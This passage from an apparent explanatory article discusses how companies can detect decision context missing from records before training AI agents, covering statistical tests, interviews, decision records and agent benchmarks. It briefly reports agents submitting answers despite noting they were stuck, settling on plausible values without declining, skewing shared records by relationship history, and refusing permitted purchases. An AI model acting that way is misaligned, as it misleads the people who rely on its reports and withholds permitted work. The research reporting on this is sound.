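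Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The law defines this for bail judges, but a firm has to choose its own definition. If it trained its agent only to avoid late payment, the agent would turn away some of the customers that the lenders with the slider had apparently sought for their orders.

The bail study suggests that training an agent only on the best decision-makers would gain little. The good and poor judges used the recorded information in very similar ways, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates for defendants who looked similar on file. An agent trained to imitate the best judges would therefore behave much like one trained to imitate the worst, because neither agent would receive the information that made the best judges better.

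## How to detect that records lack the real reasons

A company can train an agent to decide like its best people only if the agent receives the information those people used. The easiest checks for missing information need only the existing records. Others need later outcomes, data from many offices, or time from the people who made the decisions.

### Identical records with different decisions

The simplest check is to look for records that match in every field but have different decisions. In the discount example, the manager approved discounts for 80% of the large customers. If two large customers asked for the same discount, the chance that they got different decisions is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The chance is the same for two small customers.

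This kind of disagreement shows that the recorded fields didn't settle the decision. It also limits how well any agent can do. If d is the chance that two identical records have different decisions, and q is the share of the more common decision, then d = 2q(1 − q), which gives

q = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

With d = 0.32, q is 0.8, so no model given only these fields can be expected to match more than 80% of the manager's decisions.

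The disagreement rate doesn't show why the decisions differ. It is 0.32 both for a manager who relies on phone calls and for one who follows her mood.

Records can lack the real reasons even when identical records always have the same decision. This would happen if account managers phoned about every large customer and no small ones, and the manager deciding the requests was responding to the calls. Including the exception code in the comparison also hides the problem. The code appears on every approval and no refusal, so no approved request would match a refused one.

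Detailed records rarely match each other. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 emergency-room patients by nine simple characteristics and got 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Records that contain free text would hardly ever match.

### Fields written after the decision

A field can't have caused a decision if someone filled it in afterwards. To check this, a company needs the full history of each field, because the latest value may have replaced an earlier one. At the discount desk, the exception code on all 100 approvals would have a later timestamp than the approval. The company should remove the code from the agent's inputs, but an investigator may still find it useful, since the person who typed it probably knew the reason for the approval.

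Timestamps don't always show the order of events. Many systems save a whole form at once and give every field the same time. A manager might also decide on the phone, type the exception code and then click "approve", which would make the code look like a possible cause of the decision. At Microsoft, one team had resolved a bug before anyone created a record for it.

An early timestamp doesn't prove that a field mattered to the decision, either. The customer's size was on file long before the request, but it is only a proxy for the real reason.

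### Accuracy on past and live cases

A company can run an agent in the background on new requests while the manager still makes every decision, then compare the agent's accuracy on these live requests with its accuracy on past ones. This would expose the model that relies on the exception code, because that model is right on all 200 past requests but only 100 live ones.

Small falls in accuracy may be due to chance. A model that is right 80% of the time will get about 149 to 171 of 200 requests right in 95% of trials. A larger fall means that a pattern the model relied on has changed, but that may only be because the manager adopted a new policy. The model that relies on size won't become less accurate as long as account managers keep their old habits.

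Running the agent in the background while a person does the work can also hide a fault in tasks with many steps, because the person's actions keep producing the signals that the model wrongly relies on. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a driving model has learned to brake when the light is on. The model would look faultless as long as a person was driving. Exposing the fault requires letting the agent act for itself, in a simulation or on cases where mistakes do little harm.

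A team that suspects a particular field can train one model with it and one without. If the model with the field predicts past decisions better but does worse in use, the field is probably misleading it. This symptom is easy to overlook. De Haan and colleagues cite three earlier driving studies in which models drove worse when given information about the past, but none of the three specifically blamed causal confusion.

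Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that extra inputs can also hurt because the training data cover too few combinations of them. The comparison also can't reveal a cause missing from the records, since neither model receives it.

### Rules that change between teams and periods

An analyst can also fit the same simple rule separately to each team, region or period. In the original records, the approval rate is 60 percentage points higher for large customers than for small ones. In a region where account managers phone about half of each group, the difference is zero. If the same manager decided both sets of requests, she is unlikely to have treated size so differently between them, so size was probably a proxy for the real reason.

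If different managers decided the requests, the managers may just have different policies. When a computer distributes requests at random, each manager gets a similar mix of customers and calls, so large differences in approval rates must come from the managers. But a rule inferred from the records can hold in every region and still be wrong. If account managers in every region phone mostly about large customers, customer size will predict approvals equally well in all of them, even if the calls are the real reason.

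*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) presents a formal test for hidden confounders, which are hidden causes that affect both the decision and the outcome. A single dataset generally can't show whether such a confounder exists, so the test compares several environments, such as hospitals or schools. In the discount example, the environments could be regional offices. The decision, T, would be whether a customer got a discount, the outcome, Y, would be whether it renewed its contract, and X would be the customer's size.

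The test uses pairs of customers, i and j, from the same office. If nothing hidden affects both discounts and renewals, j's discount (Tⱼ) may indicate that the office is generous, but it doesn't help predict whether i will renew (Yᵢ) once the analyst knows i's own discount (Tᵢ) and both customers' sizes (Xᵢ and Xⱼ). If outages are a hidden cause, j's discount suggests that an outage hit the region, which makes i more likely to leave. Under the test's assumptions, hidden confounding exists exactly when Tⱼ and Yᵢ are still related after accounting for Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ.

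The method takes two cases from each environment and tests for this relationship across all environments. It then repeats the test with other cases and combines the results.

The main assumption is that how offices decide and how customers respond vary independently between offices. This is doubtful in many companies. If an office gives more discounts because its customers are leaving, the test may report hidden confounding where there is none. Karlsson and Krijthe show that this kind of dependence can cause only false alarms. A negative result is therefore more informative than a positive one, provided that the other assumptions hold and there are enough offices to detect a problem. Either the discount practices or the hidden cause must also vary between offices.

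Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, describe a newer version with two stages:

1. In each environment, fit one model of who receives the treatment and another of the outcome.
2. Check whether the numbers in the two models vary together from one environment to the next.

A comparison of the two methods used records of American twin births, with states as the environments and simulated treatments and outcomes. The newer method detected hidden confounders more often, but it gave too many false alarms when the fitted models had the wrong form, and a positive result doesn't show which assumption failed. In other simulations, adding environments helped more than adding cases to each one, so a company with three or four offices would probably learn little. Neither method is designed to find an influence such as a manager's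 mood, which affects decisions but has no separate effect on renewals.

### Swapping the human decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use later outcomes to distinguish useful information from noise. Let X be the record, Ŷ the person's decision, treated as a prediction, and Y the outcome. If the person used no useful information from outside the record, then

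Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

so that among cases with the same record, the decisions say nothing about the outcomes. The test works as follows:

1. Choose L pairs of cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the person's mistakes, meaning decisions that didn't match the outcome.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step K times, for example 1,000.
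5. Calculate τ, the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer mistakes than the real decisions. Settle ties at random.

A small τ means that chance would rarely have done as well as the person did.

In the discount example, suppose an engineering report later shows which customers the outage hurt. This outcome is better to use than renewal, because the discount may affect renewal and the method doesn't allow for that. An analyst forms ten pairs of customers, matching customers whose forms are identical. Swapping the decisions in a pair changes the number of mistakes only if the manager approved one customer and refused the other, and the outage hurt only one of them. Suppose six pairs meet both conditions, and in five of those the manager approved the customer the outage hurt.

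To score higher than she did, a shuffled version must give the discount to the right customer in all six pairs, which has a 1/64 chance. It has a 6/64 chance of tying her by getting exactly five right. Counting half of the ties, τ is about 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625, which is suggestive but slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

All 200 requests form 100 pairs of same-sized customers, enough for the test to clearly separate the two kinds of manager. A manager who relies on calls decides differently for the two customers in about 32 pairs and is right in all of them, so τ is practically zero. A manager who follows her mood also does so in about 32 pairs, but the outage hurt just one customer in only about 10 of these. She picks the right customer in about half of those 10, no better than the coin.

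Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return. Recording these returns greatly reduces the selective labels problem. The researchers paired patients using the nine characteristics in a standard risk score. All pairs matched perfectly except 265 of the 1,808 in the last row.

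| Pairs | Swaps that remove mistakes | Swaps that add mistakes | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 1 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 2 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 4 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The doctors evidently used useful information that was not among the nine characteristics. Comparing accuracy would have missed this. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need hospital care, so they were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

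A positive result doesn't mean the information was unrecorded. For example, the score ignores whether a patient takes blood thinners. A doctor could have learned this from the patient, but it may also have been in the patient's health record.

Poor matches can cause false alarms. If the chance of a wrong alarm should be α, the real chance can be as high as

α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ + 1/(K + 1)

where ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. With 100 pairs, an ε of only 0.001 raises this limit by nearly 10 percentage points. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues forced all 500 cases into pairs, and the test reported hidden expertise every time although there was none.

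The test can also miss real expertise. In simulations where the record was useless and only the expert's extra knowledge helped, 1,200 cases were enough to detect an expert who was right about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time to be detected. The test detects only information that helps to predict the outcome, so it will usually miss a manager's hidden reason if that reason is a friendship.

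Identical records are scarce, so Alur and colleagues (2024) group cases that no model from a chosen family can usefully tell apart, even if the records differ. Using simple decision trees, they reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, and again found that the doctors' decisions added information. However, this conclusion depends on the chosen family, because a more capable model might find the same information in the record.

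### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, without looking for the cause itself. Karlsson and Krijthe note that an analyst can always explore these what-if cases, whereas direct evidence of hidden confounding isn't always available.

Suppose 60 of the 100 approved customers renewed their contracts, compared with 80 of the 100 refused ones. An analyst might conclude that discounts drive customers away. A common measure of how easily a hidden cause could explain this is the E-value. It is the smallest strength that the cause's links with both the action and the outcome would need, as a ratio of probabilities, to account for the whole difference. With RR as the ratio between the two groups' outcome rates, the formula is

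E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using its inverse. Here the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75 and its inverse is 1.33, so E = 2. A hidden cause would have to be linked to both the discount and renewal by a factor of at least 2, unless a stronger link to one made up for a weaker link to the other.

At the discount desk, every approved customer had a call and no refused customer did, so the link between calls and approval is as strong as it can be. If customers hurt by the outage renew 60% of the time and others 80%, with or without a discount, the harm explains the entire difference in renewals between approved and refused customers, even though the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.33.

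Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, use simulated data based on a real question at Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether customers who add a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking make more bookings over the next six months. It couldn't force customers to buy extras, and loyal customers may be more likely both to add products and to return. The size of the resulting error follows

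bias² = ρ² × C_Y² × C_D² × S²

The analyst can estimate S² from the data but has to make assumptions about the other three terms. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden cause explains. C_D² measures how much the hidden cause would improve predictions of who gets the treatment. ρ² measures how closely the hidden cause's effects on the treatment and the outcome are related, and analysts usually set it to 1, the worst case.

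C_D² equals R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of treatment assignment that the hidden cause explains. If C_Y² and R² are both 0.1, the bias is at most about 0.105 × S. At the discount desk, the call fully determines who gets the discount, so R² is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the bias.

An analyst who didn't know about the calls wouldn't choose such an extreme value. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* therefore recommends discussing specific hidden causes and comparing the E-value with the strength of recorded ones. But *confoundvis* (2026) warns that a hidden cause may be stronger than anything measured. It also calculates several sensitivity measures for one medical dataset, including an E-value of 1.70 and a robustness value of 0.062, and notes that these measures are on different scales.

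A threshold also doesn't show how likely such a cause is. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes starting with a range of plausible strengths and calculating a probability. That probability depends on the range the analyst chooses, and she would again need to know something about the calls to choose it well.

### Asking the people who decided

The company could show the manager an old request with one field changed, such as the customer's size from "large" to "small", and ask her to decide again. If she asks whether the account manager has phoned, the company learns that the form lacks something she needs. Her decision alone can mislead, because without a call to rely on, she may refuse both versions or guess from the customer's size, which would make that proxy look like her real reason. De Haan and colleagues use a related method, expert queries,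 to choose between recorded causes.

Interviews about real decisions avoid this problem. The company should choose the decisions at random, because people tend to remember unusual cases, and ask about them soon after they are made, as Aranda and Venolia did at Microsoft.

If a share s of decisions depended on unrecorded context, the chance that n interviews all miss it is (1 − s)ⁿ. With a share of 20%, the chance that 20 interviews all miss it is about 1%. With a share of 5%, that chance is 36%, and the company would need 59 interviews to bring it below 5%. The formula assumes that people recognise and admit what influenced them.

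### Changing one detail for an agent

Changing "large" to "small" on a form can show whether an agent relies on size, but not whether the manager did. Agents are easier to test this way because a tester can give them the same case many times.

The result needs a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave a language model 919 medical questions and then changed the patient's gender. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, but it also did so in 14.1% of cases when the researchers only reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence of a strong reaction to gender.

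Some researchers recommend subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording of similar length from the effect of the change being tested. They also measure shifts in the model's probabilities to catch effects that don't change its final choice, such as a fall from 95% to 85% for one answer. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The method did detect a small but real gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

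*RelLedger* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether relationships affect what agents record. In the main experiments, an agent learns of an event, such as a colleague submitting work late, and decides whether to add a fixed message about it to a shared record. The researchers kept the event, message and risk the same but varied whether the agent had a friendly, neutral or hostile history with the person concerned. They also varied the agent's history with an unrelated person in the same way.

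Claude Sonnet 5 sent one factual notice 62 percentage points more often when the history was hostile than when it was friendly. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Claude's gap was about 1 point for a message that warned against working with the person. The gaps were also small when the instructions stated the consequences of an unnecessary report and of a missed one.

Other agents saw only the resulting record, and they checked the events much more often when the sender's history was hostile. When the researchers made sure the record always included the message, the largest gap fell from 67 points to 13. An agent's relationships can therefore become unrecorded context for later readers.

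The direction of the effect varied between tasks. In simulated company workflows, where the agent looked up a customer's history and could write to a ledger, Claude recorded events 37.5 points less often after a strained history than after a warm one. A company that tested only one kind of task could draw the wrong conclusion about another.

Huang and colleagues also show why testers need to vary the two histories together. Let t be 1 if the history with the person concerned is hostile and 0 if it isn't, and let u be the same for the unrelated person. Two agents might record the event with these probabilities:

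p₁ = 0.3 + 0.1u

p₂ = 0.3 + 0.1u + 0.2tu

The agents behave identically unless both histories are hostile, in which case their behavior differs by 20 percentage points. A tester who never tries that combination can't tell the agents apart, no matter how many times she repeats the other three.

### Choosing and combining the tests

| Fault | Test that can reveal it | What else could produce the same result |
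|---|---|---|
| A field was written after the decision | Field history | Someone corrected a field that was already filled in |
| The learner relies on a misleading field | Live accuracy, with and without the field | Too few examples of some combinations |
| A recorded feature is only a proxy | Comparison across teams and periods | Teams have different policies |
| Something outside the record affects decisions | Identical records with different decisions | Random mistakes |
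| People use helpful information from outside the record | Swapping human decisions | Poorly matched pairs |
| A hidden cause affects decisions and outcomes | Tests across many environments | Offices adjust their policies to their results |
| The agent reacts to an irrelevant detail | Changing one detail | General sensitivity to wording |

Sensitivity analysis isn't in the table because it can't reveal a fault. It is useful for drawing conclusions about effects, such as whether discounts keep customers.

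A company could start by checking the history of each field, because a field written after the decision can spoil the comparison of identical records. If identical records then have different decisions, it could interview people about 20 or so recent cases. Interviews cost more than another analysis of the data, but they can reveal what information is missing so the company can search for it. Where the company has reliable outcomes, swapping the decisions can show whether the missing information was useful. It could also compare teams if it has enough of them. Before the agent makes decisions on its own, the company should run it in the background on live cases and test how it reacts when details are changed.

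### Why clean results don't prove that the records are complete

Different combinations of rule and context can produce the same records, so no test that uses only the records can prove them complete. A hidden cause can fit any set of approval rates. For example, records might give an approval rate, P(approved | x), for each kind of request x. If every request also has a hidden number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the manager approves whenever u is below that rate, the recorded rates are reproduced exactly. The records would look the same whether u stood for a coin toss or for how convincing an account manager sounded on the phone.

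Outcomes and data from several offices can rule out some hidden causes, but only with further assumptions. Karlsson and Krijthe acknowledge that their test replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with other assumptions that the data can't confirm. Justifying those assumptions requires knowledge of how the offices work, which has to come from outside the records.

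## Finding the missing context or recording it

Once interviews have revealed that the manager relies on phone calls, the company needs to check whether any system recorded them. If recordings exist, the agent needs access to them and has to find the right one among thousands. If the calls weren't recorded, the company can only record the reasons for future decisions or let the agent ask people.

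### A test where the answer is in another system

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the missing context can be recovered. The test software generates a fictional company and simulates the business applications that hold its contracts, support tickets, recorded calls and documents. In one example, a customer drops a planned addition to its contract, and the salesperson picks "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list of reasons in the sales system. On a recorded call, someone from the customer explains that its board cancelled the purchase because of an outage. An agent that reads only the sales system will give the wrong reason for the cancellation.

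The main test uses one generated company, a large financial technology firm with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Each of its eight questions depends on a fact that neither the question nor any document states, but that other data imply. One asks how large a service credit the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. (A service credit is a discount for failing to provide the promised service.) An agent can work out the answer as follows:

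1. Find the contract, which runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024. Its service-credit field contains 0.
2. Search the 23 recorded calls with this customer. At the end of the call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson promises five percentage points off for every month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. She caps the total at 15 points, starts the credit in the first such month, and mentions that the promise isn't in the contract paperwork yet.
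3. Look up the customer's eleven support tickets. Four are urgent, dated 6 December 2023 and 1 March, 31 May and 18 September 2024.
4. Apply the rule. Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the cap reduces the credit to 15%.
5. Count the months from December 2023 to the end of the contract in September 2024, which gives 10.

A run counts as correct only if the percentage, the starting month and the number of months are all right.

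Gruenbaum and colleagues paired each of six language models with two agent programs, one of which could also run code that the model wrote. Each of the 12 agents tried every question three times, for 24 runs per agent. The last column of the table gives results on 27 other questions, whose rules were all written down.

| Model | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Written rules, with code (of 27) |
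|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the questions with written rules, running code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 1 to 22. Running code didn't help with hidden facts. A script can read thousands of records, but the agent still has to work out which ones the company relies on. A company that tested its agents only on questions with written rules would see no difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

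The agents did best when someone had stated the missing fact on a call, as in the service-credit question. They got 54 of 144 such runs right, and Claude Fable 5.1 got all 12 of its runs right without code. Another question required inferring the rules behind an old sales report and applying them to current data. Only the two strongest models succeeded, and they did so every time.

On two questions, the agents together were right in only 1 of 72 runs. One question was which engineer had the most open work on the product roadmap, and the agent had to notice that one of two roadmap projects had stopped changing. The other was which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed, when only one proposal's price was still valid on the day of signing. The agents built on the two strongest models made fewer searches and other tool calls on these questions than on any of the others, and they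 never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents may have found a plausible value and stopped looking, but can't confirm this because they didn't keep the answers or the individual searches.

Every question in this test has an answer in the company's systems, and declining to answer counts as a mistake, but an agent at a real company doesn't know whether more searching will find anything. The test may also make the calls too easy to use, because the important remark always comes last and is unrelated to the rest of the conversation. The results come from a single generated company, with too few runs to support most comparisons between agents. Nobody measured how well a person would do. The researchers work for Eon, which developed the benchmark.

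### Organising the records a company already has

Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of the facts that a new employee learns in the first few weeks, such as which system holds the official sales figures. They haven't tested this yet, but other studies suggest it could help. Zheng, Wu and Liu (*ENTLORE*, 2026) wrote 907 questions about 2,341 routine documents in which many relationships between people, teams and projects are only implied. They tried 56 combinations of models and ways of accessing the documents. Turning the documents into a network of linked entities or a knowledge base that the agent could browse worked best among the methods that a company could use.

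Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested their shared store of company rules on ten invented purchase requests, which an agent had to either process correctly or refuse. Nine documents contained the 11 purchasing rules along with irrelevant material. The table shows how often two models responded correctly over four runs of each request.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
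| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| The five most similar passages | 70% | 80% |
| The shared store of rules | 88% | 95% |

In one case, an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the code for the department that pays. A finance policy required one for every purchase, but the search for similar passages missed the policy because it didn't resemble the request. The rule store could supply it because it retrieved rules by the situations they applied to. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, caused by one rule that the software had written too broadly when extracting it from a document.

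The test was small and used invented data, and every rule was already in a document. Each entry in the store also gave the rule's purpose, but Kirchdorfer and colleagues didn't test a version without purposes, so the results don't show whether recording the purposes helped.

*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports that coding agents that could look up a team's recorded product decisions complied with them 49 percentage points more often than agents that saw only the code. Most of the difference came from decisions that weren't visible in the code. The test had only eight tasks, and the better-informed agents also wrote a specification first and could consult the records while working, so the lookup may not account for the whole gain.

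An agent may also ignore what it has been given. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined how well coding agents follow the instruction files that developers write for them. The agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. So a company that adds "check for a call from the account manager" to its store still has to test whether the agent checks.

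### Recording decisions as people make them

If no record of the calls exists, the company can start creating one. Software teams have done this with architecture decision records, short notes kept alongside the code that explain why the team chose a design. *Context Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study of more than 900 public code repositories that used such records. About half had fewer than five records, which suggests many teams tried the practice and gave it up, although a small project may have had only a few decisions worth explaining. Where teams kept using the records, several people usually shared the work.

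*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) notes that use of decision records is still low but rising. Counting records doesn't show whether the reasons in them are true. Teams can choose between several templates, but according to *One Size Fits All?* (2026), they often choose by habit because few studies have compared the templates.

An assistant could make recording easier by asking at the right moment. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks the programmer to make design decisions during the work. It keeps the answers in a list that both can edit and links each decision to the code that implements it. The questions are meant to slow the programmer down and keep them thinking about the design instead of just approving the assistant's plans. A similar assistant at the discount desk could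 ask the manager about a call before she clicks "approve", when she still remembers it and hasn't yet had to defend the decision.

### Context graphs

Gupta and Garg (2025), in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, propose recording decisions across a whole company. They write for Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that could profit from investing in the kind of startup they recommend. Their basic unit is the "decision trace", which records the information gathered for a decision, the policy that applied, any exception and who approved it, and what changed as a result. Linking these traces to customers, incidents and policies produces a "context graph", which people and agents can search for precedents.

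Gupta and Garg's main example is a renewal discount. Company policy limits these discounts to 10% unless somebody approves an exception for poor service. An agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint from a customer threatening to cancel, and a similar exception that a vice president approved last quarter. It proposes 20%, and the finance department agrees. The sales system would normally keep only "20% discount", but the agent can save everything it gathered. They argue that startups whose agents carry out the work are best placed to save this context, because a data warehouse receives its data only after the decision, when much of the context is gone.

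This argument works well for information that passes through the agent. But suppose the person in finance approved the discount because the customer's director had phoned her. The trace would connect her approval to three outages that hadn't influenced her, and a later agent would find a well-documented but wrong reason. To avoid this, the trace could separate what the agent gathered from what the approver says she relied on. Gupta and Garg mention discounts approved on video calls as a gap in today's records, but a trace would fill that gap only if someone recorded the call or told the agent about it.

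They also expect every automated decision to add another trace. Those traces could turn an agent's guesses into precedents unless each one shows who made the decision.

Gupta and Garg offer examples but no measurements. *DNative-Twin* (2026) tests a related idea by building graphs of decisions from public business logs covering 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. The logs didn't contain the details of the decisions, so the researchers had to add them. The test therefore shows that software can build such graphs on a large scale, but not that a real company's logs contain the reasons to put in them.

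The research firm Forrester gives the most detailed criticism. Its *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* argues that many traces already exist but are scattered across tools for tracking tasks and investigating incidents. It agrees that companies have rarely recorded why they made decisions, such as why they ended up with three separate customer databases. But it warns that companies already struggle to keep simple software inventories up to date. Reasons go out of date too, and unless people maintain the graph, agents will learn from precedents that no longer apply.

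Forrester also expects the idea to work best for software development and incident response, where people already do most of the work in digital tools. Pricing exceptions and credit decisions often depend on phone calls and hallway conversations. Capturing those would mean transcribing nearly everything people say at work.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) is more optimistic about recording decisions but lists similar difficulties, including the security risk of combining information from systems a company had kept separate. In the disciplinary example from the first section, an agent that could read the employee's file might understand a supervisor's refusal, but it might also reveal the file's contents to someone who shouldn't see them.

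### When people record the wrong reason

A required field makes people enter something, but what they enter may not be true. *Agentic Context Management* observes that recorded reasons are often justifications written afterwards. As Garfinkel found at the clinic, people write records with possible critics in mind. A manager who gives a discount as a favour can write "customer relationship", and her entry will look as good as an honest one.

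Recording facts instead of reasons would help somewhat. Before deciding, the manager could enter whether an account manager had phoned and what the call confirmed. The company could check this entry against its phone log, which it can't do with a reason like "customer relationship". Making the entry before the decision also avoids the problem with the exception code, though it still wouldn't reveal a favour.

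If people also move sensitive conversations where nobody records them, the reasons still missing would mostly be favours, office politics and personal matters. An agent trained on these records would see respectable reasons for nearly every decision and might conclude that the company always decides that way.

According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing tacit knowledge at work, most of it goes unshared because people are too busy or have few informal conversations. The paper also cites studies that found it is common for people to hide knowledge deliberately. A quicker form would help people who are busy, but it wouldn't persuade someone who gains from keeping others uninformed.

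Explaining all 200 decisions at two minutes each would also take the manager six hours and 40 minutes. The company could ask her only about decisions that a simple rule gets wrong. The size rule gets 40 wrong, so explaining those would take an hour and 20 minutes. She would report that an account manager had confirmed harm to the 20 small customers she approved, and that nobody had phoned about the 20 large ones she refused. The company should also ask about a few decisions the rule gets right, because a rule based on a proxy could happen to match every decision and leave no exceptions to ask about.

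### When a question is worth asking

An agent can also ask about the call when it needs to know. This works for facts that a person can state but not for tacit knowledge. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) draws the same distinction in its classification of what makes office tasks hard for agents.

Under the old pattern of calls, the agent's best guess from the customer's size is wrong 20% of the time. If a wrong decision costs m and a question costs c, asking is worthwhile on average when c < 0.2m. For a wrong decision that costs $500, a question is worth asking if it takes less than $100 of people's time. If account managers phoned equally often about both kinds of customer, the limit would rise to $250.

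Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure the value of a question without needing to know how likely each answer is. They compare the situation in which a hidden fact is true with the one in which it isn't:

Δ = min<sub>x</sub> max{ℓ(x, without the fact), ℓ(x, with the fact)}

Here x is a plan the agent could choose, and ℓ is the plan's loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody can carry out. The formula finds the plan with the lowest worst-case loss. If Δ is 0, one plan is best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

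For the discount desk, let a right decision have a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. The right decision is to approve the discount if there was a call and refuse it if there wasn't, so the call has a Δ of 1. If a call from any account manager is enough, the caller's name has a Δ of 0.

### How well agents ask

Agents have so far been poor at asking for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured. The agent had a tool for sending questions to a language model that played a person. This model supplied a missing piece only if the question was about that piece, and otherwise returned "irrelevant question". The table shows the share of tasks that each tested model completed within three attempts.

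| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Claude also needed to explore before it could ask good questions. In the database tasks, its questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the data, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. A discount agent that asks all its questions before opening the customer's file would probably miss a lot as well.

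An agent that asks about everything isn't much use either, so Trinh and colleagues score both the share of gaps the agent resolves (R) and the share of its questions that are relevant (P):

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores just 14.5%.

Training can improve how well models find missing context. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each useful question, took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model then asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it hadn't seen before. Training on either database or programming tasks also helped with the other. But every task in the test had gaps, so the results don't show whether the trained model would also ask questions when nothing was missing.

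Newer models had similar trouble in the study by Tang and colleagues, which covers 43 planning tasks such as delivery routes and staff schedules. In one task, the agent's records allow a vehicle to return by 11:40, but a person knows that it has to be back by 10:00. Other hidden facts sound just as important but don't change the best plan. When the four models were given all the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the hidden facts, the failure rate rose to 58% for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and 98% for the worst, GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing.

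The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar ones that didn't. This small difference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions there, more than on the smaller tasks, but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people answer an agent's questions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated person. Tests with simulated people can therefore overstate how much an agent will learn from having its proposals rejected, because a busy manager may reject a plan without explaining why.

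The rules of both tests make asking harder than it would be in an office. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" gave the agent no information, but a real manager might well answer it by mentioning the calls. The agent could then ask about a call on every later request.

### Deferring and declining to answer

When the manager can't or won't explain her reasons, the agent can pass the whole decision to her. At T-Tech, for example, the system acted alone only when its estimated chance of being right was high enough. This works well if the agent can tell hard cases from easy ones. The discount agent can't, because its chance of being right is 80% on every request. If the company requires 90%, the agent passes all 200 requests to the manager. If it requires 75%, the agent decides them all and gets 40 wrong.

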